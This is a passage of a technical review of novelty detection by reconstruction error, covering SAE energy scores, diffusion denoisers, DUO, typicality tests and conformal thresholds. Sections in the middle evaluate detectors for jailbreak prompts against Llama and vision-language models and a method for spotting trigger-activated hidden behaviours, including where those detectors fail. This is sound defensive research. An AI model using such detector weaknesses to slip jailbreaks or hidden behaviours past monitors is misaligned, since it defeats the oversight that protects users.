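Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. The logarithm is about 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples, 6.9 for one active on 0.1%, and 0 for one active on half of them. It is the extra length an efficient code needs to record that a feature is on instead of off. The score multiplies this length by the feature's strength, so strong, rare features raise it most.

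The mean energy at layer 6 was 527.9 for clean text, 568.7 for the same text with typos in 50% of the words, 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. With typos in only 20% of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of the training data. The table gives the AUROC for telling texts with typos from clean ones. Entropy measures how uncertain the language model's predictions are, and the Mahalanobis distance here is measured from the training average to the activation.

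| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

At 80% typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the training mean flagged 99.8% of the texts with typos and 2.3% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cut the false alarms to 0.2% but caught only 88.6% of the texts with typos. At 20% typos, the AUROC was 0.815. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold at two standard deviations would catch only about 23% of those texts.

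At 20% typos, the energy score had a correlation of 0.086 with entropy and −0.069 with the Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that energy is a distinct measure, but the negative correlation is odd. Two scores that both rise on typos, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.762, should have a correlation of about 0.24 even if they are unrelated among clean texts and among texts with typos. So either the two scores are negatively correlated among texts of the same kind, or the Mahalanobis distance fell on texts with typos. We can't tell which from the AUROCs, because they come from linear classifiers trained on each score with labels, and such a classifier learns to reverse a score that falls on typos. At 80% typos, the correlations rose to 0.43 with entropy and 0.66 with the Mahalanobis distance.

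### Is it the error or the features?

The energy score combines reconstruction error with unusual features, and the features seem to dominate. The error term is defined as 1 for an activation with the median training error, so doubling that error adds only 1 to the score. A single feature of strength 4 that is active on 1% of examples adds about 18. The mean energy on clean text is 527.9, so nearly all of it must come from the features. At 50% typos the energy rises by about 41, and the error alone could cause this only if it grew by about 41 times its median.

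This assumes that the calculation followed the printed formula. If it instead divided the summed error by a median *per coordinate*, the error term would typically be about 512 for the small model, whose activations have 512 coordinates, and that is close to 527.9. But the error term would then typically be about 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates. Its mean energy on clean stories is only 771.8, which is evidence against this explanation.

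Suresh and colleagues report that the reconstruction error also rose on unfamiliar text, but they give figures only for the number of active features and the combined score. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that typos activate more features, but weak evidence that reconstruction error alone would detect typos. In an SAE that always keeps k features, the number of active features is constant, so a detector could use only the error and which features are active.

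The results on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, are based only on SAE features. Suresh and colleagues gave 9,938 such prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and used another language model to classify 4,571 of them as successful. They then examined the SAE's features at the last token of each prompt. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some of this gap is expected, because they picked these features for their correlation with success. But the total number of active features was also higher on successful prompts.

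A one-class detector that used only the number of additional features classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly. Labeling every prompt "unsuccessful" would have been correct for 54%. All the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the result does not show how well the method separates attacks from ordinary prompts.

### Denoising activations

A denoiser can replace the SAE without having to describe each activation as a sum of a few features. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations, collected from the middle layer of Llama models as they processed ordinary web text. Each diffusion model processes one token's activation at a time.

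To reconstruct an activation, they standardise each coordinate, mix the result with an equal share of Gaussian noise, and then remove the noise in 20 steps. This is σ = 1 in the earlier notation, so a typical standardised activation has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its noisy copy.

Luo and colleagues compared the diffusion model's reconstructions with an SAE's by putting each in place of the real activations in Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. The loss increased by 0.0513 with the diffusion model and 0.1976 with the SAE. The diffusion model had 3.4 billion parameters and the SAE had 1.0 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of bottleneck. They suggest that the SAE is less accurate because it has to be sparse.

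This experiment measures fidelity on familiar text. As with the autoencoders for healthy scans, a more faithful model is not necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Two other results from the same paper bear indirectly on detection. The diffusion model was trained on the base version of Llama but also worked on the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, where it increased the loss by 0.0860, compared with 0.2224 for the SAE. Fine-tuning changes the activations somewhat, and both increases were larger than on the base version, by 0.035 for the diffusion model and 0.025 for the SAE. The diffusion model's increase also grew more relative to its starting value. That might mean the diffusion model is more sensitive to unfamiliar activations, but these figures are averages over many texts and do not show whether a score could separate individual inputs.

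The other result concerns *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Strong steering makes the text less fluent, probably because the activations become unlike any that occur naturally. Adding noise to the steered activations and then denoising them made the text more fluent at a given strength of the intended effect. So the diffusion model seems to move unusual activations towards familiar ones, as a novelty score requires. But it also kept the meaning that the steering had added, and a detector would miss any unusual content that the denoiser preserves.

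Luo and colleagues mention detection only as a future use, by analogy with images. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of it. A test should check for inversion, because activations from simple, repetitive text might be easy to denoise, as images of house numbers were.

### Detectors that learn from safe prompts

New kinds of jailbreak keep appearing, so *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fits detectors only to activations from safe prompts and tests them on unsafe ones.

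The reconstruction detector relies on the observation that similar prompts tend to activate the same small set of SAE features. It sorts the safe prompts into clusters by their SAE codes. For each cluster, it learns which features to keep and slightly adjusts the SAE's weights so that the cluster's activations reconstruct well from those features alone. To score a new prompt, it finds the nearest cluster, reconstructs the prompt's activations with that cluster's version of the SAE, and measures the length of the residual. To get a low score, a prompt therefore has to fit a narrow model of one kind of safe prompt, much as Pomerleau's vehicle had a separate network for each type of road.

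A simpler detector from the same paper measures the distance between the prompt's code and the centre of its cluster, using only the most frequently active features and no reconstruction. The table gives the AUROC of both detectors, along with the Mahalanobis distance and a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe prompts.

| Language model | Reconstruction residual | Distance to cluster centre | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier with unsafe examples |
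|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

The reconstruction residual performs fairly consistently across the five larger models, but on four of the six models it scores within 0.004 of the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE. The classifier clearly outperforms every detector here, though its lead would probably shrink on kinds of attack missing from its training data. Chen and colleagues also found that a few labelled unsafe prompts, about 1% of the data, brought their detectors close to the best achievable performance.

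Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure for models that process images as well as text, in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. They first train a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, and keep the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate. This leaves at most a few dozen probabilities per input. They then train an autoencoder to reconstruct these probabilities for 320 safe inputs, and use its squared error as the novelty score. The average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak attack was 0.982, 0.984 and 0.971 on three models.

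The autoencoder trains only on safe inputs, but the classifiers train on 100 safe and 100 openly harmful ones, so the detector only has to generalize from openly harmful requests to disguised ones. The autoencoder might not add much. If it returns 0.05 at every layer and an attack gets a probability of 0.6 at ten of them, the error from those layers is 10 × 0.55², or about 3. Averaging the probabilities would presumably flag this input too.

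To test how much the autoencoder contributed, Liang and colleagues replaced it with a rule that flags an input if any layer's probability exceeds a threshold. The average AUROC fell to between 0.857 and 0.875. But a yes-or-no rule produces only one point on the ROC curve, which puts it at a disadvantage. Averaging the layers' probabilities would be a fairer comparison.

Liang, Xu and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the raw activations of all layers in an earlier account of the method, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). The average AUROC over five attacks fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, so on every model the attacks usually looked more normal than the safe inputs. With 320 training examples and more than 100,000 numbers per example, the autoencoder had little chance of learning what safe inputs have in common. The safe test inputs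 also came from a different benchmark than the training inputs, which probably made them look unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to safety.

The choice of safe test inputs affected even the full detector's performance. In the earlier paper, its average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models with safe inputs from one benchmark and between 0.968 and 0.982 with safe inputs from another.

To detect hidden behaviours that only certain triggers set off, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes getting the reconstruction from a second language model instead. This model is fine-tuned to match the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, and the novelty score is the difference between the two models' activations. The second model receives only the prompt, never the activation, so it can't learn to copy its target. If the harmless prompts contain no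 triggers, the score should stay low on harmless prompts and rise when a trigger sets off the hidden behaviour.

### Comparing codes by cosine similarity

An SAE can also detect novelty without reconstructing the input, by comparing the input's code with the average code of a familiar class. Suppose that average is (2, 1, 0, 0). An input with the code (4, 2, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 1 with it, one with (2, 0, 0, 1) has 0.8 and one with (0, 0, 3, 1) has 0. The SAE might reconstruct all three inputs perfectly, in which case their reconstruction errors would be the same, but comparing codes can still reveal familiar features in an unfamiliar combination.

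Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a cosine similarity score on the activations of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers and stored the average code of each class. A new image's score is the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. A low score marks the image as out-of-distribution.

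On a vision transformer, the average AUROC over eight novel collections was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, the lead was smaller, 0.896 to 0.893. Handwritten digits were easy to detect, at 0.986 on the transformer. Near-OOD images, such as those in SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, are still hard to detect. The score on SSB-Hard was 0.726 on the transformer and 0.643 on ResNet-50, where a detector based on the classifier's largest output got 0.725. Cosine similarity worked better overall than the other distances tested on the codes, possibly because the pattern of active features matters more than their strength.

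Karmacharya and colleagues leave language models to future work. Their method compares an input with its predicted class, which a prompt doesn't have, but the clusters of Chen and colleagues could replace the classes. Chen and colleagues' distance to the cluster centre is the closest existing equivalent, though it sums absolute differences and so also depends on how strong the features are.

### What does a high SAE error mean?

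One possibility is that the SAE is poor. An SAE with too few features, too strong a penalty or too little training has high errors on familiar activations as well. Its errors can also be concentrated on certain activations, such as the long ones that Naihin and Stambler's SAE reconstructed very badly. Most such problems would show up as high errors or low explained variance on held-out familiar text. Suresh and colleagues retrained their SAEs from three other random starting points and got nearly identical energy distributions, so their result doesn't depend on one unlucky training run. But SAEs with the same design and data could still share weaknesses.

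The SAE may also fail to capture familiar content. Suppose a direction occurs with strength 5 in one activation out of 100,000. Leaving it out adds only 25/100,000, or 0.00025, to the average squared error, so training puts little pressure on an SAE with limited features to represent it. Every activation that contains the direction then has a squared error of at least 25 and looks novel. Yet ten trillion tokens of training text would contain the direction about 100 million times, so the language model may handle it well.

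Content that the SAE fails to capture in *every* activation raises all the errors and hides small differences. Suppose the error on familiar tokens averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a novel input adds 5 per token. The AUROC for a single token is then about 0.64. Averaging over 50 tokens would raise it to about 0.99 if the errors were independent, but errors within one text usually aren't, so the real gain would be smaller.

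Even a good SAE can only show that an activation is unlike the ones it trained on. This hardly matters in the TinyStories experiment, because the language model and the SAE trained on the same text. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an existing SAE trained on activations from chat conversations, which are a tiny and unrepresentative part of what Llama has processed. Typos in 80% of the words raised the mean energy from 771.8 to 858.9, but the energies of text with and without typos overlapped more than in the small model. They attribute the overlap to Llama's broader training data, which probably contained many typos.

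To find out whether an input is unfamiliar to the language model itself, researchers need other evidence, such as whether its answers get worse. Typos in 5% of the words of the questions lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features also rose, but these are averages, so they don't show whether the questions with the most unusual activations were the ones Llama got wrong.

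## What can be added to catch what reconstruction misses?

Most remedies keep the reconstruction error and add a second measurement to catch one kind of input that the error misses. Others change the training so that the model reconstructs such inputs poorly.

### Codes far from the training data

PCA reconstructs the point (20, 0) perfectly, although it lies far outside the thin cloud. Its code is unusual, though: it is 20, while the training codes have a standard deviation of 2. Denouden and colleagues therefore add a Mahalanobis distance between codes to the reconstruction error. If z is the input's code, and μ and C are the mean and covariance matrix of the training codes, the distance is

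√((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a one-number code, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, which is 10 for (20, 0). The reconstruction error and the distance have different scales, so Denouden and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar inputs and add the results. In the thin-cloud example, familiar points have an average combined score of about 2. The point (20, 0) scores about 17, and (0, 2), which has an ordinary code but a large error, scores about 71.

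On MNIST, with one digit as the familiar class, the combined score had a higher AUROC than plain reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits, at the code length that suited reconstruction error best. The largest loss was on the digit 5, where AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.802 with a code of only two numbers.

The combined score also depends less on the code length. With 2 as the familiar digit, it stayed between 0.918 and 0.938 at every code length from 4 to 64 numbers, while the plain error got only 0.696 at 64. With 512 numbers, the combined score did worse than the plain error, at 0.662 against 0.691. This is probably because the network computed those 512 numbers from only about 98, so some directions in the code space had almost no spread, and the distance divides by the spread.

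The detector needs little extra storage, just one mean and one covariance matrix. But these describe the codes well only if the codes form a single cluster. If half the familiar codes are 0 and half are 10, the mean is 5, so a novel code of 5 has a distance of zero.

A *memory module* restricts which codes the decoder can receive. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the decoder receives a weighted average of stored codes in place of the input's own code. The network learns the stored codes during training and computes the weights from the cosine similarity between the input's code and each stored code. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average can't lie further out than the furthest stored code. If the furthest stored code is 6 in the thin-cloud example, (20, 0) is reconstructed no further out than (6, 0), with a squared error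 of at least 196.

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the formula that turns them into weights can make one weight at most 7.4 times another. With 100 stored codes, no weight can exceed about 0.07. The average would mix all the codes, which could reproduce some anomalies well. Gong and colleagues therefore set weights below a threshold to zero, rescale the rest, and penalise spread-out weights during training. The memory size must also be chosen.

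### Raising the error outside the data

Ordinary training lowers the error on familiar inputs and ignores it elsewhere. A *normalised autoencoder*, which Yoon and colleagues introduced, is trained to have high error elsewhere too. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy, which defines a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Here T is a constant called the temperature, and Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Z makes the density integrate to one. Training maximises the density of the training data, which means minimising the average of E(x)/T + log Z. Low error anywhere increases Z, so reconstructing inputs that are not in the data raises the training loss. PCA could not be trained this way because its error is zero along an infinite line, which would make Z infinite.

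Nobody can compute Z directly for a large network, but training needs only its gradient. The gradient of the whole loss is 1/T times

(average gradient of E over the data) − (average gradient of E over samples from p).

Each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on samples from the model's own density. To draw these samples, the program starts from some points and repeatedly moves each one a small step towards lower error, with some random noise added. The samples collect wherever the error is low, including regions with no real data.

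At the optimum, p equals the density of the training data, so the error is a constant minus T times the log density. Das and colleagues checked this on two-dimensional points drawn from two round clusters. The learned and true log densities had a correlation of 0.979 over a grid, but the code had three dimensions, one more than the data, so there was no bottleneck. The learned values were least accurate far from the clusters, which is the region that matters for novelty detection.

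The training is hard to keep stable. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025), physicists at the Large Hadron Collider tried to detect simulated semi-visible jets among jets from top-quark events, describing each jet by eight numbers. A plain autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as its reconstruction error kept falling. Shrinking the code from six numbers to two made no difference.

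A normalised autoencoder did better at first, but its loss is the difference between two average errors, and training could lower it indefinitely by making both averages enormous. A modified loss prevented this. But after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUROC began to fall while the difference stayed near zero. This can happen because two sets of points can have the same average error and still lie in different places.

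The CMS physicists therefore replaced the difference in error with the *Wasserstein distance*. This is the average distance between the model's samples and real jets when each sample is paired with a jet in the way that makes the average smallest. If all the jets were at 0 and all the samples at 100, with equal errors, the difference in error would be 0 and the Wasserstein distance would be 100. Training with this distance was stable, and the AUROC peaked where the distance was smallest, so they could decide when to stop training without any examples of the signal. The detector matched or beat the earlier normalised autoencoders, even when every hidden layer was wider than the input.

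Computing the distance took about 90% of the training time, and training could be ten times slower than for a normalised autoencoder. Scoring a jet takes no more computation than with a plain autoencoder. But each jet was described by only eight numbers, and Das and colleagues point out that averages over the model's samples are hard to compute in high dimensions.

Even a perfect normalised autoencoder would only recover the density of its training data. Glow assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on, so a density score can still be too high for simple, unfamiliar inputs.

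### When some familiar inputs are harder than others

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) argue in *ARES* against using a single error threshold for all inputs. In their example, a factory's sensors record varied activity on weekdays and almost none at weekends. Weekday readings have large reconstruction errors even when nothing is wrong, while a little activity on a Sunday is suspicious but barely raises the error. When they trained an autoencoder on all ten digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 and low for a 2.

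One detector finds the ten training examples whose codes are closest to the new input's code, and subtracts the median of their errors from the input's error. An input with an error of 0.1 then scores 0.08 if that median is 0.02, but 0.04 if it is 0.06.

The subtraction alone doesn't fix inversion. If a simple novel input's code lies among those of complex familiar inputs, its error is smaller than its neighbours', so the subtraction gives a negative score. The detector therefore adds half the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of codes around the input's code with the density around its neighbours. Unlike a single Mahalanobis distance, this factor works when the codes form several clusters.

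With nine digits familiar and one novel, the average AUROC rose from 0.800 for plain reconstruction error to 0.933. With only one digit familiar, there was less variation to correct for, and the average rose from 0.970 to 0.979. On pictures of clothing the gains were small, but the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.916, when only one kind of clothing was familiar.

Scoring takes only 1% to 4% of the total time including training, but the detector has to store the code and error of every training example. It is also sensitive to anomalies in those examples, because a new anomaly can then have similar ones among its neighbours. With nine digits familiar, adding 0.5% of anomalies to the training data lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.684. Using 500 neighbours instead of ten raised it to 0.814.

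### How strongly a denoiser reacts to a small change

None of these remedies was designed for a diffusion model that denoises novel inputs more easily than familiar ones. Another signal is how much a denoiser's output changes when its noisy input changes slightly.

Let J be the *Jacobian* of the denoiser D at a noisy input y, the matrix of rates at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. For the ideal denoiser, J shows how uncertain the clean input is. The probability density of a clean input x given y is p(x) g(y − x)/p_σ(y). By Tweedie's formula, the gradient of its logarithm with respect to y is

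(x − y)/σ² − (D(y) − y)/σ² = (x − D(y))/σ².

So a small change in y makes the clean inputs on that side of the mean more likely. D(y) is the average of x under this density, and differentiating the average gives

J = (1/σ²) × average of x (x − D(y))ᵀ = (posterior covariance)/σ².

The posterior covariance describes how widely the possible clean inputs are spread around their mean. In the example of 0s and 10s with σ = 3, a noisy value of y = 5 is equally likely to have come from either. The posterior variance there is 25 and the denoiser's slope is 25/9, so moving y by 0.1 moves the output by about 0.28. At y = 0, where the clean value is almost certainly 0, the same change moves the output by only 0.004.

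For familiar inputs, the average posterior variance equals the average squared error, but for novel ones the two can be very different:

| Noise level σ | Familiar 0 and 10: error and variance | Novel 5: error | Novel 5: variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.7 |
| 30 | 24.3 | 0.7 | 24.3 |

At σ = 10, the novel value has a much lower error than the familiar ones but a slightly higher variance. Javid and colleagues prove that when familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and novel data lie midway between them, the total variance is higher for the novel data at every noise level, though the gap vanishes as the noise grows.

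However, sensitivity can't replace reconstruction error. If the familiar data are Gaussian, the ideal denoiser multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, so J is the same for every input. A detector that used only J would miss (0, 2), which reconstruction error catches easily.

### EigenScore

For a small colour image, J has more than nine million entries, so *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates only its largest eigenvalues, which measure the uncertainty along the most uncertain directions. The program adds noise to the image, picks a few random directions, and runs the denoiser on the noisy image moved slightly forwards and backwards along each. The difference between the two outputs shows how J stretches that direction. The program takes these differences as its new directions, makes them perpendicular to each other, and repeats. After a few rounds, the directions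 line up with those that J stretches most. The detector adds up the largest eigenvalues, averages the total over noise draws, converts the average at each noise level to a z-score using familiar images, and sums the z-scores.

The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its method. It concludes that a denoiser's average error must be larger on novel inputs than on familiar ones, but its proof compares two denoisers on the same data. The halved sensor readings from an earlier example and the house numbers are both counterexamples to this conclusion. Shoushtari is also an author of DUO, which proves that the error can be lower on novel inputs.

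### DUO

DUO measures sensitivity at one of the denoiser's internal layers, because later layers can weaken the signal before it reaches the output. It sets itself up using 500 familiar images and a frozen diffusion model:

1. It rotates the familiar images or turns them upside down, and picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals.
2. It keeps the three noise levels, out of five, at which that layer's sensitivity varies least among familiar images relative to its average.
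3. It uses the altered copies again to decide how much weight the reconstruction error should get.

To score a new image, DUO adds noise, moves the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions, and records how the chosen layer's activations change. The sensitivity is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between these 32 responses. DUO uses familiar images to standardise the sensitivity and the squared error, then takes their weighted average. Measuring the sensitivity takes 64 network evaluations at each of three noise levels, and the error takes five more, for a total of 197.

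The table shows AUROCs from Javid and colleagues for six of the 12 pairs of image collections they tested, and the average over all 12:

| Familiar | Novel | Squared error | Sensitivity | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
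| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

The many-level reconstruction method of Graham and colleagues scored 0.817 on the same pairs. DUO is also faster, at 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 3.62 for Graham's method and 9.48 for EigenScore, which needs 7,000 evaluations. With ImageNet-64 as the familiar data, DUO scored 0.952 on house numbers, where Graham's method had scored 0.208.

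DUO still does poorly when CIFAR-100 is familiar and the novel images are faces (AUROC 0.544) or CIFAR-10 photographs (0.657). The choice of layer and noise levels seems to be part of the problem with faces. When Javid and colleagues used a separate sample of face images to make that choice, the AUROC rose to 0.769, but a real user wouldn't have such a sample. Using rotated copies to make the choice could also work poorly for some data. For example, a rotated blood cell is as normal as the original, so it doesn't help identify which layer responds to novelty.

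### When combining two scores helps

Suppose we standardise two scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar inputs. Let a and b be their averages on novel inputs, and ρ their correlation on familiar ones. If the first score gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the distance between the novel and familiar averages, in standard deviations of the combined score, is

[wa + (1 − w)b] / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ).

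If novel inputs raise each of two scores by one standard deviation on average, and all the scores follow bell curves of equal width, each score alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Their equal-weight average has an AUROC of 0.84 if they are uncorrelated on familiar inputs, but only 0.77 if their correlation is 0.9, because the second score then mostly repeats the first. If novel inputs lower one score by one standard deviation and raise the other by the same amount, the average has an AUROC of 0.5. So combining scores helps most when both rise on novel inputs and don't vary together on familiar ones.

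Javid and colleagues prove that with the best possible weights, the combination is never worse than either score alone by this measure of distance. The best weights depend on a and b, which are unknown until the novel inputs arrive, so DUO estimates them from the rotated copies. For CIFAR-100, the copies raised sensitivity by 1.27 standard deviations and the error by 0.15, so the error got a weight of 0.32. On faces, the error was informative and sensitivity was at chance. Equal weights would have raised the AUROC on faces from 0.544 to 0.614 but lowered it on house numbers from 0.839 to 0.679.

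### Is the input typical?

The two-sided test on the log density mentioned earlier is called a *typicality* test. A set of inputs is typical if the average of −log p over the set is close to its expected value, the entropy of the familiar distribution. The guarantee that familiar inputs meet this condition relies on averaging over many of them, and Hong, Kheirandish and colleagues (2026) note in *LACToS* that the test performs poorly on single inputs.

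LACToS gets around this by applying the test inside one image. It divides the image into patches of about 25 similar neighbouring pixels and treats each patch's pixels as independent draws, which is only roughly true. A diffusion model produces several possible reconstructions, and the detector compares the patch's pixels with the distribution of values in them. This helps where a normal region can look very different from one image to the next. If a spot is equally often black or white, the average reconstruction is grey, so a novel grey pixel gets no error, like the 5 among 0s and 10s. A histogram of the reconstructions shows that grey never occurs. LACToS was more consistent than earlier methods across tumour scans, faces and X-rays of baggage.

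SCOPED tests whether a single input is typical. It divides the squared length of the log density's slope by the total curvature. For Gaussian data with variance 1 on each of 100 axes, this ratio is the input's squared length divided by 100, so it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a faulty sensor halves every reading, the ratio drops to about 0.25, more than five standard deviations below normal, though reconstruction error would make these readings look more normal than the training data. In Javid and colleagues' tests, SCOPED averaged 0.756. It scored 0.821 on faces when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, a case where DUO struggled, but only 0.446 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

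### Using pretrained features

Another approach is to score the features of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) does this without changing the network or using any labels. It compares two scores that don't use reconstruction error: a single Mahalanobis distance, and ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes SCOPED's ratio.

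Using features from DINOv3, a large image model, ReSCOPED distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from familiar CIFAR-100 ones with an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.657 for DUO. The comparison is uneven because DINOv3 was trained on a much larger and broader set of images and could learn distinctions that a model trained only on CIFAR-100 cannot.

With smaller or older networks, the better detector depended on the data. As the networks grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them nearly disappeared, for text as well as images, so the Mahalanobis distance was about as good without needing a diffusion model. ReSCOPED also takes little compute, with two minutes of training and about 5 extra milliseconds per input on Qwen3-4B, a language model. However, both methods need a pretrained network whose features suit the data, which may not exist for data such as particle jets or readings from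 an unusual sensor.

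## How should a threshold be set, and how can one tell whether the detector works?

A threshold based on held-out familiar data can limit a detector's false alarm rate, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will catch novel inputs. Checking that requires separate tests on novel inputs. Even a detector that passes them measures only unfamiliarity, which is a poor guide to some of a model's mistakes.

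### Percentiles and z-scores

The usual first step is to score a *calibration set*, a sample of familiar inputs not used in training. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores can then let the detector accept about 95% of familiar inputs. Training inputs are a poor substitute because the network has learned to reconstruct them, so their errors tend to be lower than those of other familiar inputs. A threshold based on them would cause more false alarms than intended.

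Another option is to convert each score to a z-score and flag anything more than two or three standard deviations above the calibration mean. If the scores are normally distributed, 2.3% of familiar inputs lie above two standard deviations and 0.13% above three. Reconstruction errors often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. If they followed an exponential distribution, for example, 5.0% and 1.8% of familiar inputs would be flagged, so the stricter threshold would cause nearly 14 times as many false alarms as the normal distribution predicts.

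People usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting falsified sensor data.

### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* gives a guarantee about false alarms without assuming any particular shape for the scores. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it for a calibration set of n inputs as

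p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.11, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.40. If a new input scores 0.33, only one calibration score is higher, so p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. A new input that scores 0.50 gets p = 1/10 = 0.1, the lowest value possible with nine calibration inputs. A detector that flags inputs with p ≤ 0.05 therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs, and one that uses p ≤ 0.001 needs at least 999.

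If the new input is familiar, all ten scores come from the same source, so each has a 1/10 chance of being the highest. By the same reasoning, a detector that flags inputs with p ≤ α raises a false alarm on a familiar input with probability at most α.

The argument holds if the designer fixes the scoring rule without using the calibration set and if the calibration inputs and new familiar inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution.

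The guarantee doesn't cover novel inputs. A detector that assigns random scores satisfies it, flagging 5% of familiar inputs and 5% of novel ones. A detector with inverted scores also satisfies it and would usually flag even fewer novel inputs. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) derives a bound on missed anomalies for a reconstruction score, but only by assuming that anomalies score higher on average, which rules out inverted scores.

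A p-value of 0.01 means that a familiar input would get a p-value this low at most 1% of the time, not that the input has a 1% chance of being familiar.

### Limits of the guarantee

The bound on false alarms holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a user has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that an unlucky set can push the false alarm rate above the bound for all later inputs. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the detector flags anything above the fifth-highest calibration score. The false alarm rate then averages 5% across calibration sets, but for about one set in twenty it is above 9%. With 9,999 calibration inputs it is almost always between 4.5% and 5.5%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter p-values whose bound holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these catch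 fewer outliers.

The bound also holds only on average over familiar inputs. In the factory whose sensors are busy on weekdays and quiet at weekends, a 5% rate overall could be 7% on weekdays and 0% at weekends. One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) compares each particle shower only with calibration showers of similar energy, which bounds the false alarm rate within each energy range. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth weights instead of groups, so that a count of bike rentals, for example, is compared mainly with counts from similar times of day. Both approaches leave fewer relevant calibration inputs for each comparison.

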